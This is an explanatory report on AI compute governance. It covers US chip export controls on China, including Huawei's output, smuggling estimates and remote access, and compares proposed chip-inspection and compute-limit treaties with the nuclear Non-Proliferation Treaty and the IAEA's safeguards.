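Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are slower, so its output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Lithography limits the speed of each Chinese chip. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made lithography machines to change this before 2030. Nvidia's current B300 performs 6.75 times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027. On 8-bit numbers, the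 Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits the number of chips. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's output for 2026 shows how little of this memory comes from China:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
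| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

CXMT has started to make HBM3, the generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. SMIC's factories are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that they could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

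Other forecasts are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make more chips than Epoch AI expects, but still put its output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These comparisons use peak arithmetic speed, which is somewhat unfair to Huawei. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for serving customers, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei also links more chips into one system than Nvidia does. But its software is immature, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish on its Ascend chips.

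These shortages are the best evidence that the controls work. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so Huawei evidently preferred foreign parts while it could get them. It is now designing some chips around slower memory. Controls on the goods it lacks are also the ones that depend most on allied cooperation.

### Smuggling

Finished chips have been much harder to keep out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute at the time.

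Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways and combined the results. The first method started from public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers deducted an allowance for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up for undetected cases. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method started from sales in China. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave 700,000.

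Both halves rest on weak evidence. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the listed allegations. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The calculation for the Chinese end relies heavily on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, which estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 builds on the same study, so the similar results support each other less than they seem to.

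Trade statistics offer a more independent check on Epoch AI's range. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of this size on one route makes the lower end of the range look quite plausible.

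### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, which US rules generally allowed at the time. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported by The Korea Times. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. It has not charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

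The allegation that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China rests largely on a discrepancy that Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When BIS put the company on the Entity List in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that diversion took place. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the listing also named a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies diverting chips.

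US officials also suspect Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of spying for China. No court has ruled on this, and China calls the accusation "groundless", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his relationship with her. The board reinstated him on the day the US blacklisted Megaspeed, after President Trump intervened.

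The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped its own sales. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed it to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Washington relaxed enforcement for diplomatic reasons. It is also somewhat unclear what the listing adds. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports a former official's complaint that the listing omits the provision that would apply to chips made in Taiwan, but notes that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced ones.

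### Remote access

Renting let Chinese companies use advanced chips without smuggling them. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute. Their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models was higher, at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, close to Huawei's entire output for the year.

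Some of the equipment came from Aivres, the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of the company. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in 2023 but did not list Aivres, which shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers.

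ChinaTalk modelled how far the November rule on remote access would set China back. By the end of 2028, each 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by a little more than a month in reaching a given level of frontier compute. BIS would have to stop roughly half of the rented compute to cause a six-month delay. The exemption for recommendation systems could undermine the rule. The operator of Johor's two largest sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance, and BIS will have to judge what that company is using its chips for.

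Chinese developers expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president has warned of slower training. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with the developer Moonshot as saying that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. These are predictions, and existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. But remote access is probably easier to restrict than smuggling, because large rented data centres are easy to spot and their landlords can be questioned.

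### Stockpiles and legal sales

China also bought a good deal of its compute legally. ChinaTalk estimated in April that these purchases came to more than 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. About 86 percent of that total came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had modified to comply with American export limits. The largest share came from 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion understates what China gained, because the H20 is good at running finished models.

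Chinese companies stocked up before each new restriction. In the last months of 2024, they accumulated about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American controls on it took effect. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026, which would mean the controls on memory took about two years to have their full effect.

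In January 2026 the United States opened the way for sales of the H200, which the Institute for Progress estimates is almost six times as powerful as the H20. China then effectively blocked imports to steer its companies towards domestic chips. The companies still wanted the H200. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of them for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have provided nearly as much compute as China was renting abroad. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The weak demand for licensed H200s inside China was therefore mostly the result of Beijing's decision.

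### What stricter or looser controls would do

In December 2026 Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared two American policies. It measured the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then narrows. Under strict enforcement, the United States polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which widens the 2027 gap from 6x to 12x. The results for 2030 also depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production:

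| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely muddle along between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep it from committing to either. It also argues that even the transactional policy requires Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals, because otherwise Chinese companies would have little reason to use the approved route.

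Within each column, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead, but the controls may also affect how fast China's production grows. If strict enforcement pushed China from slow to fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5x, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. The United States would have had a larger lead only in the years before 2030.

### Buying time or speeding up self-reliance

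The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that the controls bought time but also promoted a separate Chinese industry. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to a fifth, and the bank UBS thinks Chinese makers could supply nearly 90 percent of the market in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. Huawei is also working on stacking processor layers, which would partly make up for its lack of EUV machines. Epoch AI notes that export controls don't cover many of the machines used for this, and expects the first AI chip of this kind in 2030.

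Export controls also have a cost for the United States. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, models how lost sales to China would reduce chipmakers' revenue and therefore their research spending.

Market share is weak evidence of self-reliance, however. If China keeps foreign chips out, Chinese makers can hold 90 percent of the market while the country remains badly short of chips. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei's production will fall well short of domestic demand, so American chips would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei's. It expects the Chinese government to protect its chipmakers through procurement rules whatever the US does.

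Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports that argument. When Washington offered a chip better than any made in China, Beijing refused it, giving up compute to protect its own industry. Relaxing the controls did not make China more dependent on American chips, despite the hopes of Jensen Huang and others. Critics can answer that Beijing refused because it had learned from years of controls not to rely on American supply. Under either explanation, the refusal suggests that offering more chips now would do little to slow China's drive for self-reliance.

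There is fairly strong evidence that the controls will keep China behind in chip production until about 2030. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory makers expand much faster than most analysts expect, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028. Forecasts for later years are only guesses. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by the law and economics centre ICLE, thinks the controls will help China win in the long run unless AI itself changes things sooner. People who expect decisive advances in AI within a few years therefore have more reason to favour the controls than people who expect a contest lasting decades.

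### What changes if the buyer consents

China never agreed to any of these restrictions. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, and American investigators can't follow a shipment past the border. Under an agreement that limited both countries, China's government would have a reason to prosecute private smugglers, because their undeclared chips could put China in breach. Smuggling by traders would probably shrink. The greater danger would be a government hiding chips itself, because it would have far more money and better cover than any trader.

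A treaty could also tolerate much less smuggling than export controls can. Smuggled chips equal to 3 percent of the world's stock barely affect the American lead, so export controls can still work despite them. But 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days at 40 percent of their peak speed. Those chips are now scattered among many buyers, who would have to bring them together first, but a party that wanted to break a limit on training would need only a small part of them.

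Inspectors would start with only a rough idea of how many chips to look for. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for China's compute in April spanned 3 million H100-equivalents, more than its central estimate. Because China relies on foreign suppliers, inspectors could compare its declaration with the suppliers' sales records. Those records will become less useful as China makes a larger share of its chips itself.

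The H200 episode also suggests that offering chips may not win China's consent to an agreement. Beijing turned down a better chip than its own industry could make, although Chinese companies wanted it. It might accept a larger offer, or one that Washington could not withdraw at will, but nobody has tested that yet.

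## Access to chips in exchange for inspections: the nuclear precedent

Governments have traded technology for inspections since the 1950s, when the United States began supplying other countries with research reactors and fuel on condition that they not use them to make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, gradually took over the inspections. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 extended the arrangement to nearly every country and is the usual model for an agreement that would trade access to chips for inspections.

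### The nuclear bargain

The NPT has two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them but must not give them to anyone else. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also let the IAEA check that they are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. The agency's records, inspections and cameras are together called safeguards.

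These states get two things in return. Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits members that have the technology to help the others use it. In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. About 190 states have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

Article III ties exports to inspections. A member may not send nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards there.

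The inspections took a long time to develop. Belfield notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It got its present model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. Each state keeps accounts for every part of its nuclear industry, and at the end of each period the plant operator measures what is actually there:

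material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods. It is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling, and they use seals and cameras between visits. They look for signs of cheating such as dummy fuel rods, false shipping records and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection.

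The inspection effort depends on how much material would be dangerous and how quickly a state could use it. The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The quantities and conversion times below are from the agency's current glossary (IAEA), and the detection goals are from its earlier *Safeguards Glossary* (2001).

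| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
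| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA allows more time in countries where it has found no sign of secret activities. Its inspectors cannot check everything, so they take samples large enough to give a target chance of detecting that a significant quantity is missing. In 2001 the agency set that chance at 90 percent where it wanted high assurance and 20 percent where it would accept low assurance.

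Accounting is least reliable at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Gradual theft within that margin could go undetected, which is one reason inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

The thresholds are partly political. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore already considers the agency chronically underfunded. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

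### What the failures changed

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union and France, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and publishing common export rules in 1978. In 1992 the group decided that its members should sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, but in 2008 it exempted India at the urging of the United States. Chip suppliers would face the same temptation to waive the conditions for an important customer.

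Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of it was in the same complex as buildings that inspectors had been visiting for years. The old inspections could check what Iraq declared but not whether it had declared everything.

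In 1993 the agency began a programme to close this gap, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol, which is voluntary, report on their uranium mines and the manufacture of nuclear equipment, as well as on nuclear material. They also admit inspectors at short notice to places they have not declared, where the inspectors can take swabs and test them for traces of uranium. An agreement on chips would have to address from the start whether states' declarations are complete.

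North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, after the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors. When inspections began in 1992, samples soon suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors see two suspicious sites and announced it would leave the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003.

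Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors had noticed the discrepancy in its nuclear declaration within months, but other governments had no effective response. The IAEA (2020) reported that it was still monitoring the programme from outside the country and preparing for a possible return.

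### Iran since June 2025

Iran has stayed in the NPT but has shut inspectors out of most of its programme. It had accepted unusually close monitoring under a 2015 agreement, but cut this back in stages after the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By November they had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025), but a second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 and have had no access to other facilities.

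Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but nobody outside Iran has done so since the strikes, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The UN nuclear agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material.

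Enforcement has stalled too. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. But Russia and China can veto new sanctions and probably will, according to Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

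Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the US president threatens further attacks. It also reminded the International Atomic Energy Agency to keep its information confidential, after the US government offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian programme. A register of data centres would raise a similar worry, because an adversary could use it to target a country's largest computing sites.

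### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the NPT's export rule.

Governments would first require developers to report any training run above a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, assess its risks beforehand, protect the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. The new agency would then turn these national rules into common standards. It would grow out of the international AI summits and the government institutes that test AI models.

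The agency would then check compliance, beginning with the least intrusive methods. It could first compare companies' promises with independent testers' findings. Later it might monitor chips remotely in ways that hide the content of the computation, and eventually send inspectors to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help members benefit from the technology, for instance by assisting them in building computing infrastructure.

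Belfield divides the Secure Chips Agreement itself into four steps:

1. Each advanced chip receives a unique identifier, and a registry records every transfer from the factory to the chip's destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder of a chip becomes legally responsible for it. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder has to answer for it, and random audits test the records.
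3. Manufacturers build in security features that could, for example, confirm a chip's location or stop it from working without a renewed permit.
4. Members stop exporting advanced chips in large quantities to any state that the agency has not found compliant. A state that later complies can start importing again.

The producing countries would have to turn away customers. Belfield thinks they would do this because a "compute haven", a country that attracted AI developers by leaving them unregulated, would undercut their own rules and expose them to unsafe models. This assumes that they regulate AI developers strictly enough to be undercut. The United States, whose cooperation matters most, does not currently restrict the size of training runs on its own territory.

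Belfield also assumed in 2024 that the American export controls would last for the foreseeable future, so the agreement could use them as leverage. The controls are still in place but are less dependable. The US government agreed to allow sales of H200s to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, with no conditions on how safely the buyers train their models. A country that can simply buy chips has less reason to accept inspections.

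### Other conditions for access

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive version in 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or data centres. It would check whether a government's own regulators enforced common standards, much as international bodies already do for aviation safety and money laundering. Members could refuse to export AI hardware to uncertified countries or to import goods made there using AI. This would need far fewer international inspectors than Belfield's agency. It is well suited to careless governments but offers little protection against dishonest ones.

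The United States has meanwhile set conditions on chip exports by itself. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have doubled a country's chip allocation in return for security commitments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. These deals show that buyers will accept conditions, at least from the dominant supplier, but the conditions were mainly meant to keep the chips away from China. The deals resemble the American reactor deals of the 1950s more than the NPT, since one government writes the terms and judges whether the buyer has met them.

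The most demanding drafts, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would bind the leading powers as well as their customers.

### How far the analogy holds

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both use a scarce input in a large, conspicuous facility, and both can produce something dangerous. The comparison is stronger in some respects than in others.

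Supply is more concentrated for chips than for nuclear technology, which favours an exchange of access for inspections. Uranium is mined on several continents, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme with designs stolen from a European company. Stolen designs would not be enough to build an advanced chip factory, which also needs machines that only ASML makes. China is the weak point, because a country that the agreement shut out could turn to Huawei if China was willing to spare the chips. About 1 percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would provide the equivalent of 10,000 H100s.

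Chips also have more civilian value than nuclear technology. Only about 30 countries operate nuclear power plants, so most NPT members hardly use the technology they were offered for giving up nuclear weapons, which they were not going to build anyway. Nearly every country wants AI, so access to chips is a better reward and losing it is a harsher penalty. Refusing access is also more expensive for the supplier country, because its companies lose sales. Even a large reward is not always enough, and China turned away the H200.

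Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas some nuclear material sticks to pipes. Deciding how many chips should count as a significant quantity is harder. If members banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 H100s might be a sensible figure. That many chips would need about 290 days for such a run, so inspectors could visit every six months and arrive in time. But 100,000 H100s could finish in 29 days, so inspectors would have to check a large site at least monthly. The figure would also need regular revision. Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous today as in 1968, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs for a given ability.

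AI chips **become obsolete quickly**, unlike nuclear material. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so North Korea lost nothing it already had when it left the NPT. Belfield argues that an excluded country would soon fall behind. This is a good argument if the country wants to compete with the world's best models, but a weaker one if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous capability, because old chips don't slow down. Ten thousand H100s will still be able to complete the same forbidden training run after sales of H100s end, and algorithmic progress will make the resulting model more capable.

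Permitted and forbidden uses are much harder to tell apart for chips than for uranium. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent and weapons need about 90 percent, so a stock at 60 percent is an obvious warning. The distinction is imperfect, because enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes about three-quarters of the work of making it weapons-grade. A chip, by contrast, keeps no physical trace of its past computations, so inspectors would have to rely on logs and other records to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use. The total FLOP of a training run is the nearest equivalent to an enrichment level, but it indicates only roughly what the finished model can do.

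The last difference is that there is **no agreed danger**. By 1968 governments knew what a nuclear weapon could do, and most did not want their neighbours to have one. They have no comparable experience with advanced AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will gradually show how serious the threat is.

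That is a fair answer to the doubt about evidence, but a government that accepts that AI is a security matter could still conclude that it should build more AI. The NPT depended on states fearing other countries' bombs, while a safety agreement also depends on them fearing that their own models could get out of control.

### The objection that it protects a privileged group

Many states regard the NPT as unfair. The five recognised nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads more than half a century after they promised to negotiate disarmament. They also accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under what Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* calls voluntary offer agreements. The Iranian newspaper Iran Daily complains that states without the bomb have met with suspicion when pursuing the peaceful technology that Article IV promises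 them. Iran has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but countries that comply with the treaty make similar ones.

A chip agreement could create the same resentment, because the countries that already make advanced chips and lead in AI would decide who else may have the chips. Belfield expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to object if they lose access over inadequate regulation. Excluded states would also have more reason to smuggle chips, build their own factories or find methods that need less compute.

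Belfield's main reply is that the existing controls are already unequal. They deny China advanced chips and set no conditions it could meet to receive them, whereas his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now than in 2024 because Washington has licensed some sales, but the licences depend on changing US policy, and a country cannot earn them by regulating AI well. Belfield would also have the agency share the benefits of AI, although the NPT's record suggests that importers should ask for specific quantities of chips or computing time instead of a general promise.

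Defenders of the NPT can also argue that an unequal treaty may still be worth having. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. The treaty is only part of the reason. Many states gave up the idea of a bomb because the United States or the Soviet Union protected them. But most governments have evidently preferred an unfair treaty to a world with many more nuclear powers.

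The terms of the Secure Chips Agreement would be fairer than those of the NPT, because its members would also have to keep their own training runs within the common safety rules. But the agreement would be hard to enforce against its strongest member. If the United States broke the rules, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to stop supplying it with machines, processors and memory. They are very unlikely to do that, because the Netherlands relies on the United States for protection against Russia, and the other three rely on it for protection against China and North Korea. The agreement also couldn't do much about China, which is already largely cut off and is building its own industry. The threat of losing access would therefore work best on countries that import chips and are not close to the frontier. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to train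 a dangerous model first, would have to agree to limit themselves.

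## Limits on chips and training: the draft treaties and the Montreal Protocol

A treaty in which the United States and China limited themselves would need a shared numerical cap. The cap could apply to the chips a country makes, the chips it owns, the computing power in one place, or the computation used in one training run. Each type of cap leaves gaps, so the more detailed drafts combine several.

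### What an agreement could limit

A limit on production is attractive because few factories make AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that producing countries agree on annual quotas and license their manufacturers to fill them. It compares these to the quotas the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for makers of controlled drugs. TSMC in Taiwan would have to make most of the production cuts.

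But a quota does not touch the chips already in use, and it has to be very tight to matter. The 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026 exceed the world's entire stock in April, roughly 20 million. If production froze at that rate, the stock would double within about a year. In the long run a constant rate of production leads to a constant stock:

long-run stock = annual production × useful life of a chip

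If chips last five years, holding the stock at 20 million H100-equivalents would require producers to cut output to 4 million a year, about a sixth of what Nvidia is expected to make. The quota would also have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, because a manufacturer allowed to sell only a fixed number of chips would make faster ones.

A limit on the number of chips a country owns covers the chips it already has as well as new ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships this way, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships to comply. But a limit on ownership does not control how the chips are used. A country allowed one million H100-equivalents could use them all for one training run and reach 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, in about a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. Negotiators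 would also have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts against Malaysia's limit or China's.

A limit on the computing power in one place slows large training runs, which usually need chips that exchange data very quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that this will work for long. They cite Google DeepMind research in which groups of chips trained a model together over connections with about a hundredth of the usual capacity, with comparable results. A small cluster can also finish a large run if its owner is willing to wait.

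A limit on the total FLOP of a single training run targets dangerous abilities most directly, since a model's abilities depend heavily on the computation used to train it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 similarly capped individual underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But nobody outside a data centre can easily see how large a training run is, and a developer could divide a forbidden run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which secure processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Inspectors could then add up the receipts. The necessary hardware is still years away, and even with it, the limit would not restrict how many copies of a finished model a company runs.

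### The MIRI draft and its thresholds

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. A conference version followed in July 2026. MIRI has long argued that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The draft's fifteen articles would bind the United States and China first and other countries later.

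Article I forbids members to develop artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence. Articles II and IV set the limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of any approval |
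| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer needs inspectors' approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit on further training, or post-training, is lower because developers have already published the weights of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can forbid anyone to improve them much.

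For a run that needs approval, the developer would give inspectors supervised access to its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. An American company would therefore have to let Chinese officials check its training code to train a fairly modest model. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

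Many existing models are well above the limit. In the following table, the figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 come from Belfield and the others from Scher and colleagues.

| Model | Developer and year | Training FLOP | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
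| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, keeps the same limits and cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Under these limits, companies would have to train smaller models than those they released in 2023.

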